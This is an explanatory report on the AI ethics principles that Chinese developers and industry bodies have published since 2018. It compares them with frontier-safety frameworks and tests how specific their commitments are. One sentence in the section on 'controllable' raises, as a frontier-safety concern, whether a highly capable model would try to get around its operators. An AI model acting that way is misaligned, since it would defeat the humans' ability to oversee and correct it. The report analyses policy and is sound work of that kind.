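# AI ethics principles of Chinese developers: what they say, what they leave out, and how they compare with frontier-safety frameworks

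## The documents, their authors and the question they raise

AI ethics principles are published lists of values that an organisation thinks should guide the building and use of artificial intelligence. Chinese technology companies began to announce such lists in 2018, starting with Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. A state-backed research institute, an industry alliance and a government expert committee followed in 2019. These texts list goals such as fairness, privacy, safety and human control. They seldom specify what a company will measure, which result would make it stop, or who outside the company could check.

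Western organisations were doing much the same at the time. According to a timeline by the technology news site TechNode (2019), OpenAI published its charter a few weeks before Baidu's announcement, and Google published its principles twelve days after it. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 study by MERICS, a Berlin institute for research on China, describes a wide gap between principle and practice in many countries. MERICS thought the gap was especially pronounced in China because the Communist Party relies on AI for its governance programme and ranks state control above individual rights.

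### Three kinds of document

Ethics principles usually come from one organisation and consist of values. Tencent, for example, wants AI to be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, in the words of its policy think tank, the Tencent Research Institute.

In a joint industry pledge, many companies sign a single text, usually drafted by an industry body. Seventeen Chinese companies signed one in December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), hereafter the 2024 Safety Commitments.

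A frontier-safety framework is a developer's written policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks, and for limiting or halting work when a model reaches a set threshold, or red line. Severe risks are large-scale harms: AI-aided cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published such a policy in December 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the business news outlet Yicai, that an internal committee must now approve the release of a model's weights (its trained parameters, which anyone can then download) once the model matches the strongest open-weight model in a risk area.

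The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, fall between two of these kinds. They are a joint pledge, but the signatories promised to write their own frameworks.

### A timeline, 2018 to 2026

- **26 May 2018.** Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, discussed the company's AI principles at a government data conference in Guizhou province, by TechNode's account. There are four, and Baidu later put them in its 2020 report on environmental, social and governance matters, as the investment manager Federated Hermes noted.
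- **Late 2018.** Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, proposed the company's four principles, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Jason Si, the head of the Tencent Research Institute, explained them at a law conference on 3 December. TechNode considered Si's speech the fullest public discussion of AI principles to come out of China, and still too thin to persuade a sceptic.
- **March 2019.** The heads of Baidu and Tencent submitted proposals for AI ethics rules during the yearly session of China's legislature and its political advisory body. Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, described the proposals in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation.
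- **25 May 2019.** The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, released the Beijing AI Principles. The lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leading universities endorsed the text the same day, according to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019).
- **31 May 2019.** The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) released a draft Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline and took comments until 30 June. New America's *Translation* (2019) gives its 18 articles in English.
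- **17 June 2019.** An expert committee under the science ministry issued eight Governance Principles for "responsible AI", available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019).
- **2019.** Megvii, a facial-recognition company, published its own ethics principles.
- **21 May 2024.** The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, was the only Chinese signatory.
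- **December 2024.** The AIIA announced the 2024 Safety Commitments. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among the 17 signatories.
- **3 December 2026.** DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy on systemic risk in the "transparency centre" of its website.

Some accounts disagree on the dates of these texts, partly because a speech and a publication can be years apart. MERICS treats Tencent's principles as a document issued in 2018, but TechNode reported in June 2019 that neither Tencent nor Baidu had published its principles yet.

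### Who is who

Two ministries are behind most of the joint and official texts. One, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry), oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that advises it on technology policy. In October 2017 a group of institutions led by CAICT launched the AIIA. New America, which calls the alliance "pseudo-official", counted more than 250 regular members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, by mid-2019. Its description is consistent with what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about Chinese AI alliances in general. Guangdong province has described them as an "important lever and vehicle for the government", and Chinese analysts call them "linkers", meaning brokers between parties that need one another.

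The Ministry of Science and Technology backs BAAI together with Beijing's city government, and the ministry's expert committee wrote the Governance Principles. According to MERICS, the committee had seven members, including executives from the online retailer JD.com and from Megvii. Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, was also a member. Megvii therefore contributed to the government's principles in the same year that it published its own, and it signed the AIIA's commitments in 2024. Because so few people and firms were involved in so many texts, a similarity between two of them is weak evidence that their authors reached the same view independently.

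The Cyberspace Administration of China, rather than either ministry, is the main regulator of what AI services show the public. It led the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Technical detail often comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its publications include standards that set out how a provider should test a service, and broader guidance such as the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, which opens with its own principles. A company in China can therefore find the same value, such as "controllability", in its own code, an alliance's pledge, a standard and a regulation, but only the regulation is legally binding.

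### Self-discipline, and one word for safety and security

The Joint Pledge belongs to a class of rules that Chinese officials call self-discipline (自律), which companies adopt under official guidance, without legal penalties. English versions often use "self-regulation" instead, and the English text of the 2024 Safety Commitments uses both terms in its opening paragraph. In China the state takes part from the start, although "self-regulation" can suggest an industry that writes rules to keep the state at a distance. MERICS cites a CAICT white paper that named companies as the main bodies governing AI in the near term, though regulators have final authority.

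Signatories to the draft pledge undertake to obey the law (Article 15), the drafters encourage companies to accept "society's supervision" (Article 16), and the AIIA keeps the right to revise and interpret the text (Article 18). No article sets a penalty or gives outsiders a way to complain. Gal nevertheless considered Article 10 unique among the world's AI principles. It calls for ethical reviews and the step-by-step development of industry supervision mechanisms, and Gal expected it to bring stronger oversight if the pledge came into effect. The Tencent Research Institute, Tencent's own think tank, put self-regulation in a "light-touch" class with social conventions and moral rules. It listed standards and regulations separately as mandatory rules, followed by criminal and international law, and called ethics "just the beginning".

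A second term, 安全 (*ānquán*), causes more trouble for readers of English because it means both safety (freedom from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection against attackers or threats to the state). The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) titled its fifth principle 安全可控, which DigiChina translates as "secure/safe and controllable". New America also uses both words in its translation of the Joint Pledge. Official translations have changed over time. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* noted that when a major Party meeting in July 2024 called for oversight of AI, the official English text used "safety", where translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security".

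The choice affects what a promise covers. A company that pledges 安全 may mean preventing dangerous chatbot advice, leaks of customer data, hacked servers, or content that the authorities regard as a threat to stability. Tencent's explanation of "reliable" AI lists digital, physical and political security. A general promise of 安全 therefore does not show that a company tests its models for severe risks, since it could keep the promise through data protection and content control alone.

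### Five parts of a specific commitment

In this report, a specific commitment has five parts: an actor, an action the actor must take, a trigger that makes the action due, a way for outsiders to check, and a consequence if the actor fails.

The vague one: "We attach great importance to AI safety and will keep our systems under control at all times."

The specific commitment reads: "Before we publish a model's weights, our safety team will set it 100 simulated break-ins to computer networks. If it completes 20 or more, we will withhold the weights. An outside laboratory will repeat the test and post the score on its own website. If we publish the weights in breach of this rule, we will report the breach to the industry ministry and release no new model for six months."

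| Part | Vague promise | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "We", with no office or person | The safety team tests; the company withholds |
| Action | "Keep under control", with no procedure | Run 100 simulated break-ins; withhold the weights |
| Trigger | "At all times", which marks no moment for action | A planned release for the test; 20 successes for withholding |
| Outside check | None | A laboratory repeats the test and posts the score |
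| Consequence | None | A report to the ministry and six months without a release |

Suppose a model from the first company helps a criminal break into a hospital's network. The company can reply that it attached great importance to safety, and nobody could show otherwise. Whether the second company ran its test, and whether the score was below 20, are matters of fact. The outside check matters because the developer otherwise holds all the evidence. Without the consequence, a company may find it easier to break the promise and apologise.

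Real promises often have only some of the parts. In a current set of responsible-AI principles, Tencent refers to "setting safety red lines" as part of its risk management. This goes beyond stating a value because it implies some kind of limit, but the principles do not specify where the lines are or what the company does when a system crosses one.

A promise can score high on this test without being strict. A developer could satisfy all five parts, set the trigger at 100 successes out of 100 and never have to withhold anything. A low score doesn't prove bad faith either, because a company may run careful tests that it never describes in public. A company whose own text is vague can also still be bound if a regulator sets the trigger and the penalty.

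### The dispute

Writers on Chinese AI policy broadly agree that the principles are general. They differ over why, and over whether it matters.

The sceptical reading is that general principles are easy to adopt and good for a company's reputation. TechNode called AI principles worldwide "fluffy, feel-good utterances we can all agree on". MERICS raised the possibility that Chinese companies' declarations were "empty commitments" serving only their reputation. It left the matter open, but noted that companies are reluctant to take on costly and slow safeguards. If the sceptical reading is right, companies should go on doing profitable things that their principles appear to rule out, and they should rarely have to give anything up to follow those principles.

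Others see such pledges as the first stage of state rule-making. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up the Joint Pledge in 2019 and 2020. According to Singer, that work became the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. On this view, a pledge is vague because it comes early, and the triggers and penalties would appear in later regulations and standards. This explanation depends largely on whether the pledge shaped those rules or merely preceded them, and on whether the state's detailed rules cover severe risks at all.

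A third view is that the generality is a gap developers must fill themselves, because they see a new model's abilities before anyone else and regulation may come after the model has spread. This is the reasoning behind the Seoul Commitments. Singer describes them as meant to get companies to identify red lines in advance and plan what to do if a model crosses them. Timing matters even more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. But a company that writes its own limits can also rewrite or ignore them. Liu, reporting on DeepSeek's policy, doubted whether companies would strictly carry out such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

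The three views are partly compatible. A pledge could fail to change its signatories' conduct and still give a ministry the outline of a later regulation. The views conflict most over severe risks that no binding rule yet covers, where outsiders have only the developer's own promise to rely on.

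## What the principles say

The Chinese AI ethics texts vary greatly in length and detail. Baidu's principles are four sentences long, while the AIIA's draft Joint Pledge has 18 articles. Tencent states its principles in four words and adds 17 sub-points. SenseTime, an AI software company known for facial recognition, divides its three principles into 36 indicators.

### What the companies published

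Tencent's "available" is mostly about access and fairness. The Tencent Research Institute explains that AI should reach as many people as possible, respect human dignity and cultural diversity, and add to human wisdom and creativity. Its algorithms should also be free of bias. The institute lists impact assessments, audits and ethics boards only as "potential mechanisms" for achieving this, so Tencent does not commit to using any of them. "Reliable" AI should withstand cyberattacks, undergo testing and protect privacy by design. "Comprehensible" AI should come with explanations of its decisions, though Tencent would give different audiences different amounts of information and counts intellectual property as a reason to disclose less. This principle also includes a right to challenge decisions made with AI and relief for people whom AI harms. "Controllable" AI should stay under effective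 human control, and its benefits should outweigh its risks. The boundary of its application should also be defined, but Tencent does not specify who should define it.

A later version, the Tencent Research Institute's *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), replaces "political security" with "social" security and adds that humans take responsibility for AI.

Baidu's highest AI ethics principle is that AI should be safe and controllable, according to MarTech Series' *Baidu’s 2022 ESG Report Highlights “Safe and Controllable” as Highest Principle*, a reprint of a company press release from 2023. The other three in the release are that AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow "instead of surpassing and replacing mankind", and bring more freedom and possibilities. None of the four covers privacy, bias or explanation, though Robin Li mentions fairness and accountability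 elsewhere in the same report. Baidu published a longer text, the Baidu AI Ethics Measures, in August 2024. According to Federated Hermes' *Baidu* (2025), the Measures add oversight by a technology ethics committee and continuing staff training.

Megvii (2019) released six principles on 8 July: integrity, human oversight, technical robustness and security, fairness and diversity, accountability, and data and privacy protection. Most use the usual "should" form, but the integrity principle ends with "we do not weaponize our technologies", the only flat prohibition in any of these company lists.

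SenseTime (2021) counted 12 principles in the code that it had published a year earlier with an institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. By November 2021 the company had cut them to three: sustainability, a human-centric approach and controllable technology. SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理前沿实践* (2022) describes 11 second-level indicators, such as lack of bias, verifiability and accountability, and 36 more detailed ones below those. A review group sorts products into five classes, from E0 (no ethical risk) to E4 (prohibited). Every AI product goes through an ethics review at project approval, at release and when it goes into operation. No other company text here comes as close to a working procedure, although SenseTime gives no example of a product that it turned down.

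Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, set up a technology ethics committee in 2022 with six principles. Cheng Li, Alibaba's chief technology officer, listed them in an interview that Alibaba Cloud republished. They are a focus on people, inclusion and integrity, safe and reliable systems, privacy protection, trustworthiness and accountability, and open collaboration. Cheng's examples came from online shopping and included a ranking algorithm that favours already popular sellers and a service that hides customers' phone numbers from couriers.

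### The joint and official texts

The Joint Pledge, translated by New America, has the widest range, and some of its articles are quite demanding. The first four set general aims: AI should respect basic rights and not weaken or replace humanity's position (Article 1), improve well-being (Article 2), avoid bias and further harm to disadvantaged people (Article 3), and not damage the public interest through abuse (Article 4).

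Article 5 is the main safety provision. Signatories would evaluate the risks of their systems, make them harder to tamper with, and ensure that humans can supervise them and take over promptly. Under Article 6 they would also be able to describe, monitor and reproduce a system's decision-making, and make its algorithms explainable, predictable, traceable and verifiable. Probably no company could have done this for a modern neural network in 2019. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) described such networks as black boxes. It noted that no fast general method is known for proving even simple properties of them, and that verification methods for large systems were "neither available nor mature". Companies would also "continuously improve" transparency under Article 6, which sets no date for reaching any of these goals.

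The rest of the second chapter covers personal data, especially minors' (Article 7); clear responsibility when harm occurs, including new forms of insurance (8); and continual testing for discrimination by race, gender, age or religion (9). The third chapter covers what the industry should do. Besides the ethics reviews of Article 10, it addresses standards (11), open-source sharing and efforts against platform monopolies (12), retraining for workers whom AI displaces (13), and research on AI's potential risks (14). In Article 11, the drafters ask signatories to improve the "measurability" of principles such as controllability, an admission that measures were still lacking. Apart from the legal and interpretive clauses already described, the closing articles contain only Article 17, which supports separate self-discipline codes for particular industries.

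The 15 Beijing AI Principles fall into three groups in the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's official English text. Seven are for research and development: do good, serve humanity, be responsible, control risks, be ethical, be diverse and inclusive, and share openly. Three concern use. Users should know enough to operate a system properly, and people it affects should give informed consent and have access to education about AI. Under the five governance principles, policymakers should be cautious about applications that may eliminate many jobs, cooperate, keep rules up to date with the technology without hindering its proper use, develop detailed guidelines for each field, and plan for the long term.

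BAAI's list of endorsers of the Beijing AI Principles includes only universities, research institutes and an industry alliance. TechNode and Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* also list Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Baidu and Tencent therefore endorsed a broader text than either had written for itself, but none of the principles' articles assigns endorsers a task.

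The science ministry's expert committee addressed its eight Governance Principles to everyone involved in AI development. New America's translation lists them as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The committee's Ethical Norms of 2021 are more detailed. Sun Yat-sen University's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2024), which reproduces them, lists six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, divided among those who manage, develop, supply and use AI.

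### Common themes and rare ones

The table shows where each theme appears. "Word only" marks a theme that a text mentions without explaining, and a dash marks one that is absent.

| Theme | Tencent | Baidu | Megvii | SenseTime | Joint Pledge | Beijing AI Principles | Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | Available | Third and fourth principles | Integrity | Human-centric | Article 2 | Do Good | I |
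| Fairness | Available | – | Fairness and Diversity | Human-centric | Articles 3, 9 | Be Ethical | II |
| Privacy | Reliable | – | Data and Privacy | Human-centric | Article 7 | For Humanity | IV |
| Robustness | Reliable | Word only ("safe") | Robustness and Security | Indicators | Article 5 | Control Risks | V |
| Transparency | Comprehensible | – | Word only ("auditable") | Indicator | Article 6 | Be Ethical | V |
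| Human control | Controllable | Word only ("controllable") | Human Oversight | Controllable technology | Article 5 | Word only ("controllability") | Word only ("controllability") |
| Accountability | Comprehensible | – | Accountability | Controllable technology | Article 8 | Be Ethical | VI |
| Sharing of benefits | Available | Second principle | Fairness and Diversity | Human-centric | Articles 9, 12 | Open and Share | III |
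| Long-term risk | Controllable | Hint ("surpassing and replacing") | – | – | Article 14, in general terms | Long-term Planning | VIII |

If a single-word mention counts, all seven texts cover human benefit, safety, human control and the sharing of benefits, and the six other than Baidu's list also cover fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Most of these themes are common worldwide. BAAI researchers analysed more than 20 well-known proposals, and Wu and colleagues report that the recurring keywords were security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability and fairness. Sharing the benefits was not among them, although every text in the table includes it. That may be a real difference of emphasis, but seven documents with overlapping authors are a small sample.

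The rarer principles are often more concrete. Only Megvii rules out weapons, only the Joint Pledge mentions insurance, and only the Beijing AI Principles warn against a "malicious AI race". Only Tencent promises relief to people harmed by AI, and SenseTime is the only company with a class of prohibited products.

### The worries of the time

Most of these texts were written before the public had heard of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Even SenseTime's report on its procedures came out in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. TechNode (2019) linked the Governance Principles to rising concern about privacy in China. Wu and colleagues opened their survey with a fatal crash in which Tesla's autopilot failed to recognise a road sweeper, and with algorithms that might treat ethnic groups unfairly in parole or loan decisions.

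Companies themselves also raised concerns about facial recognition. Yin Qi, Megvii's chief executive, told a conference that the company had brought the technology into finance five years earlier, when no industry standard or law covered it. According to Xinmin Weekly (2020), Yin described the approach of those years as developing and governing at the same time. Face scans had since spread to every part of daily life, and Yin thought the most important open problem was who holds the rights to the data in a person's likeness.

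This background explains why the drafters, when they mention attacks, mean attacks on AI systems. Tencent wants AI to withstand them, Megvii wants it to be "resilient to external attacks", and both the Joint Pledge and the Governance Principles call for resistance to tampering. Frontier-safety frameworks are largely about people using capable models to attack others. The 2019 texts cover that only through general language against abuse and illegal use, and they mention neither biological or chemical weapons nor AI-aided hacking. Companies have added to their documents since then. For example, SenseTime's current ethics page, *AI Ethics and Governance*, lists a white paper on ethical principles for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on.

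### "Controllable" and "harmony"

"Controllable" (可控) comes up more than any other safety term, and it has several meanings. In the Joint Pledge, it mainly means that a human should be able to supervise the system and take it over. The expert committee treated it as an engineering quality to "continuously improve", along with transparency and reliability, until systems can be audited. SenseTime connects it to responsibility, saying that humans develop AI, that AI serves them and stays under their control, and that humans bear the ethical responsibility for what it causes. SenseTime adds in the same passage that companies should beware of holding back technical progress.

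As part of its definition, Tencent wants the benefits to "substantially outweigh the controllable risks". Read literally, that leaves uncontrollable risks out of the comparison, though this may be an accident of translation. Baidu does not define its highest principle, "safety and controllability". When Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018, that mainly American association of companies and research groups gave self-driving cars as its example of Baidu's work in this area. Baidu had published a safety report on them that July.

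A company could therefore call a product controllable because it has an off switch, an audit log or a manager who answers for it. These are useful, but none of them shows whether a highly capable model would try to get around its operators, which is what loss of control means in a frontier-safety framework.

The word "harmony" appears in the official and academic texts, but not in the lists of Tencent, Baidu or Megvii, nor in the Joint Pledge. In the Governance Principles it describes relations between people and machines. AI should follow human values and promote "human-machine harmony", on the premise of safeguarding the security of society and respecting human rights. The Beijing drafters used it for relations among institutions and countries, which should share their experience of governance and avoid a race. They call the underlying philosophy "Optimizing Symbiosis", which Yi Zeng told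 China Daily called for deeper cooperation between organisations and between countries. Reading "harmony" only as code for political conformity misses this second use. The first use does depend partly on the security of society, and the drafters did not specify who judges what that security requires.

### Similar words in the European guidelines

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compared the eight Governance Principles with the seven key requirements of the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Earlier surveys had found much agreement among such documents. One sorted 84 of them into 11 clusters of principles, and another found eight themes in 36 influential texts. Fung and Etienne doubted that people who accept the same principle necessarily understand it the same way.

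Privacy is their clearest case. Both documents promise it, but Fung and Etienne argue that the European promise protects people's data from both the state and companies, while the Chinese one is directed at companies and malicious outsiders, with the state keeping full access. The wording alone doesn't show this, since the fourth Governance Principle condemns illegal collection of personal information and makes no exception for officials. The difference lies in the law and institutions around the text, so a table of themes like the one above cannot show it.

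The European and Chinese texts also treat fairness differently. The European group was concerned with discrimination on grounds such as gender, ethnicity or disability. Fung and Etienne found more attention in the Chinese text to upgrading industries, narrowing regional gaps and preventing data monopolies. They connected this with a broader contrast between European requirements, which set limits on AI, and Chinese principles, which indicate a direction for it. For instance, Europe requires transparency, while China asks developers to "continuously improve" it.

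Part of that contrast depends on translation. In the Chinese text as Fung and Etienne quote it, developers should eliminate discrimination "as much as possible", but New America translates the passage as "eliminate bias and discrimination", with no qualifier. Fung and Etienne's point about transparency holds in both versions.

Fung and Etienne attribute the differences mainly to Confucian ideas of virtuous government in China and Enlightenment ideas of individual rights in Europe. They also cite surveys in which Chinese respondents were unusually trusting of AI. Their own discussion of Japan complicates this account. Japan has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage and relatively low trust in government, yet its public is fairly optimistic about AI. For some of the texts, a simpler explanation may be that drafters wrote for different readers and borrowed from one another. Five of Megvii's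 six headings closely resemble those of the European group, which had published its guidelines three months earlier. Transparency is the European heading with no counterpart at Megvii.

### What the texts ask for on advanced AI

According to Fung and Etienne, China's approach to AI governance focuses on what AI is doing rather than what it might become. That describes most of the content well, but three of the texts also discuss future AI.

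Tencent's is the shortest. Under the heading "precautionary principle", Tencent asks that any AGI or ASI that may appear in future "serves the interests of humanity". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI that far exceeds them. A precautionary principle normally tells people to act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, but Tencent names no action. Its 2020 version changed the heading to "precautionary measures" but still listed no measures. In the same slides, Tencent put AGI among the next steps for AI and stated that current systems could not solve "difficult, complex" problems.

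The Beijing AI Principles' article on long-term planning encourages continuous research on the potential risks of "Augmented Intelligence", AGI and superintelligence, and says that "strategic designs should be considered" so that AI will always benefit society and nature. TechNode credited the drafters for acknowledging these risks at all and thought this put their text ahead of the OECD principles issued the same month. The eighth Governance Principle similarly calls for continued research into risks from "increasingly advanced AI", and for AI to always develop in a direction that benefits society.

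The remaining texts address the subject only indirectly, if at all. Article 14 of the Joint Pledge supports research on the potential risks of AI development but does not mention AGI. Article 1 of the pledge and Baidu's third principle oppose AI that replaces humanity, but neither explains how to detect or prevent this. Megvii's six principles and SenseTime's three do not mention the subject.

None of the texts calls for developers to do more than research and planning. Tencent and the expert committee use the stronger-sounding word "ensure", but they apply it to an outcome without specifying how to achieve it. A developer could train a far more capable model and release it without testing it, and still not violate any statement about advanced AI in these documents.

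### Three sentences under the five-part test

The fairest way to test the principles for specific commitments is to look at strong sentences on similar subjects. Tencent wants AI systems to go through "vigorous test and validation" so that they meet reasonable expectations of performance. Article 5 of the Joint Pledge reads, in part: "Ensure that the system can be supervised and promptly taken over by humans". The Beijing principle on controlling risks calls for continuous efforts to make AI more mature, robust, reliable and controllable, so that the data, the system and its surroundings are safe.

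| Part | Tencent: testing | Joint Pledge: human takeover | Beijing AI Principles: controlling risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Missing | Partly there: the signatories, but no office or person | Missing |
| Action | Partly there: test, by no stated method | There: make supervision and takeover possible | Partly there: improve, by no stated method |
| Trigger | Missing | Missing | Missing: "continuous" marks no moment |
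| Outside check | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Consequence | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The Joint Pledge is the easiest to check because an engineer could find out whether a system has a way for humans to take over. But the meaning of "promptly" depends on the system. The driver of a self-driving car may need the wheel back within a second, while a bank clerk can correct a wrongly refused loan the next day. The sentence also doesn't specify what should prompt a human to step in. Tencent's testing requirement has a similar weakness, since the company that runs the test also decides which expectations are reasonable.

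Other principles do include triggers for action. The Beijing principle on informed consent calls for ways to withdraw data and services "when unexpected circumstances occur". Megvii promises to acknowledge and address errors promptly "once identified", although Megvii would normally be the one to identify them. SenseTime's review procedure specifies who acts, what they do and the fixed points at which reviews happen. The ethics committee above it includes two outside experts, but people outside the company cannot see the result of a review.

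Western companies of the period wrote in much the same way. Pichai (2018), in *Google 的AI*, introduced Google's seven principles as concrete standards that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. The first, that AI should benefit society, has no measure or trigger, and neither does Tencent's "available". Google did go further in ruling out some uses. Its *Responsibility*, a bilingual page for Chinese developers, states that the principles also establish "specific application areas we will not pursue". The nearest Chinese equivalents are Megvii's sentence on weapons and SenseTime's prohibited class. Baidu's principles had no equivalent, and in 2024 Federated Hermes suggested that Baidu describe its own "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI whose risk would be unacceptable.

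## The view that the principles serve reputation

Sceptics point to a lack of procedures for applying companies' stated values in their daily work. In 2021 MERICS found that Chinese companies had regulated themselves mainly through high-level ethics codes, and that few had set up such procedures. Similarly, the companies' research on AI ethics identified problems such as unfair algorithms and poor data protection but mostly lacked measures to deal with them.

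MERICS still credited the companies with good intentions. Much of their research, including work on preserving privacy in machine learning, began before the government took much interest in AI ethics, so they cannot have done all of it to please officials. Companies also have a selfish reason to find the harms of their products early, which is to avoid a backlash from the public or regulators. But the sceptical case can hold even if everyone involved is sincere, because a research team may care a great deal about privacy while the executives who approve the final text remove any sentence that could delay a sale.

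### Why a vague promise is attractive

Megvii's principles ask for AI that supports "accurate and efficient" decisions. No number of errors clearly breaks a promise to be "accurate", and Megvii did not have to change anything to keep it. Dai reported in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* that the company handled about 2.4 million face checks a day in the first half of 2019. At that volume, a promise of at most one error per thousand checks would have allowed 2,400 errors a day. If Megvii had made 5,000, customers who compared their records could have shown that it had broken the promise, and it might have had to delay the next version until the rate came down.

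The general promise still earns goodwill, and companies are fairly open about wanting it. In a December 2025 booklet from SenseTime, Zhang Wang, the vice-president who chairs its ethics committee, called ethics work a responsibility to users, partners and society, and a foundation of the company's competitiveness and brand trust. Ethics work can have a commercial motive and still be useful, just as a carmaker can profit from building safer cars. But sceptics worry that a company can gain trust by publishing its principles, before anyone can tell whether it follows them.

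One objection to this argument is that readers should learn to ignore a sentence that careless companies can publish as easily as careful ones, and it should then stop earning goodwill. Perhaps few readers look closely, or perhaps a company publishes principles to avoid standing out once its rivals have published theirs, rather than to win goodwill.

The public can also punish companies. In 2018 Robin Li suggested that people in China cared less about privacy and would readily give it up for convenience. The online backlash surprised him, according to South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*, and a year later he was among the executives asking for ethical rules. MERICS describes a similar reaction to ZAO, a face-swapping app released in August 2019. Users objected to how it handled their data, regulators ordered its parent company to take corrective action,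 and WeChat restricted access to it. Authorities then required online services to review and label audiovisual content made with deep learning. A man also sued a Hangzhou wildlife park after it introduced face scans at its entrance, and won.

Concern for reputation can therefore change what companies do. In these cases, though, people could see the problem in an app on their phone or a camera at a gate. Public pressure is likely to be weaker for severe risks, because people have no similar way to tell whether a language model would help someone attack a power grid. MERICS also found that the resulting privacy rules left the government's own power to collect data almost unrestrained.

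### Testing and release speed

MERICS gave no figures for the costly and slow safeguards that companies were reluctant to adopt, but some of the costs are easy to identify. To check whether a face-recognition system makes more errors with some groups than others, a company needs labelled photographs of each group and staff to run the comparison, and it must decide how large a gap to accept. If the gap is larger than that, the company must repair the product or knowingly sell a faulty one, and the test record could later come up in court. A company that promises only to "minimize" bias, as Megvii did, can decide for itself how thoroughly to test for it.

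Cost alone is a weak explanation for companies as rich as Tencent and Alibaba, and some companies do detailed safety work when they have reason to. Baidu's principles are brief, but it was one of 11 companies that published a white paper on applying existing car-safety standards to automated driving. Its car-security laboratory also led work on a Chinese technical specification that proposed evaluations of a vehicle's data, network and hardware security. The obvious difference is that self-driving cars have to meet official road-testing rules and their fatal crashes are reported in the news.

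Competition on release speed gives companies another reason to keep their principles vague. If only one of two developers with similar models runs a six-week safety test, its rival has six weeks to win customers. Each might accept the delay under a rule that bound them both, but avoid promising it alone. This would help explain why the heads of Baidu and Tencent asked the government for rules in 2019, although they may also have wanted good publicity. The argument rests on how competitive markets work, and there is no direct evidence that a Chinese company left a test out of its principles for fear of a rival.

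These pressures also affect companies outside China. Discussing an MIT Technology Review investigation, VentureBeat wrote that Facebook defined fairness in ways that advanced its business goals. Facebook's ethics work had faced internal attempts to co-opt or suppress it after only a year or two, which VentureBeat compared with the breakdown of Google's Ethical AI team. Testing costs and competition therefore can't fully explain why MERICS found an especially wide gap between principle and practice in China, and sceptics attribute the difference to the state.

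### The state as regulator and customer

The Chinese government regulates AI companies, supports them through policy and is often one of their largest clients. For example, Megvii earned 73% of its revenue in the first half of 2019 from "city IoT solutions", according to its draft prospectus (The Star, 2019). These products help government agencies and other clients with public safety and traffic management. *Chinese A.I. Startup Megvii Files for an IPO in Hong Kong* (Elegant, 2019) reports total revenue of $133 million for the period, so city IoT solutions brought in about $97 million. It is unclear how much of this came from the police.

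Some specific promises would carry serious risks for a company in that position. If it promised not to sell face recognition for tracking people who are not suspected of a crime, it could lose contracts. It would also be publicly judging a programme of the government that regulates it. The statement "We do not weaponize our technologies" carries much less risk, because Megvii's published principles do not define "weaponize".

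MERICS thought that companies had little ability to resist the party-state's interests and had political, financial and reputational incentives to supply what it needed. The reputational incentive complicates the sceptics' account because a company has more than one audience. A foreign investor may look for respect for human rights, while a police department wants software that finds people. Both can accept a general text, but a precise one would probably disappoint one of them. And because companies have little ability to resist, one that wants to set limits but doesn't dare to would publish much the same words as one that never considered setting any.

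### Ethics pledges and sales to the police

The contrast between companies' stated principles and the products they sell is sharpest in ethnic analytics, software that infers a person's ethnic group from an image of their face. MERICS reported that several video-surveillance projects across China had required the ability to detect Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the north-western region of Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding at least a million Muslims in detention camps. It named Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk among the companies associated with developing minority-tracking software. Alibaba had developed face recognition that could pick out Uyghurs, and iFlytek had supplied speech recognition that helped police monitor communications in minority languages.

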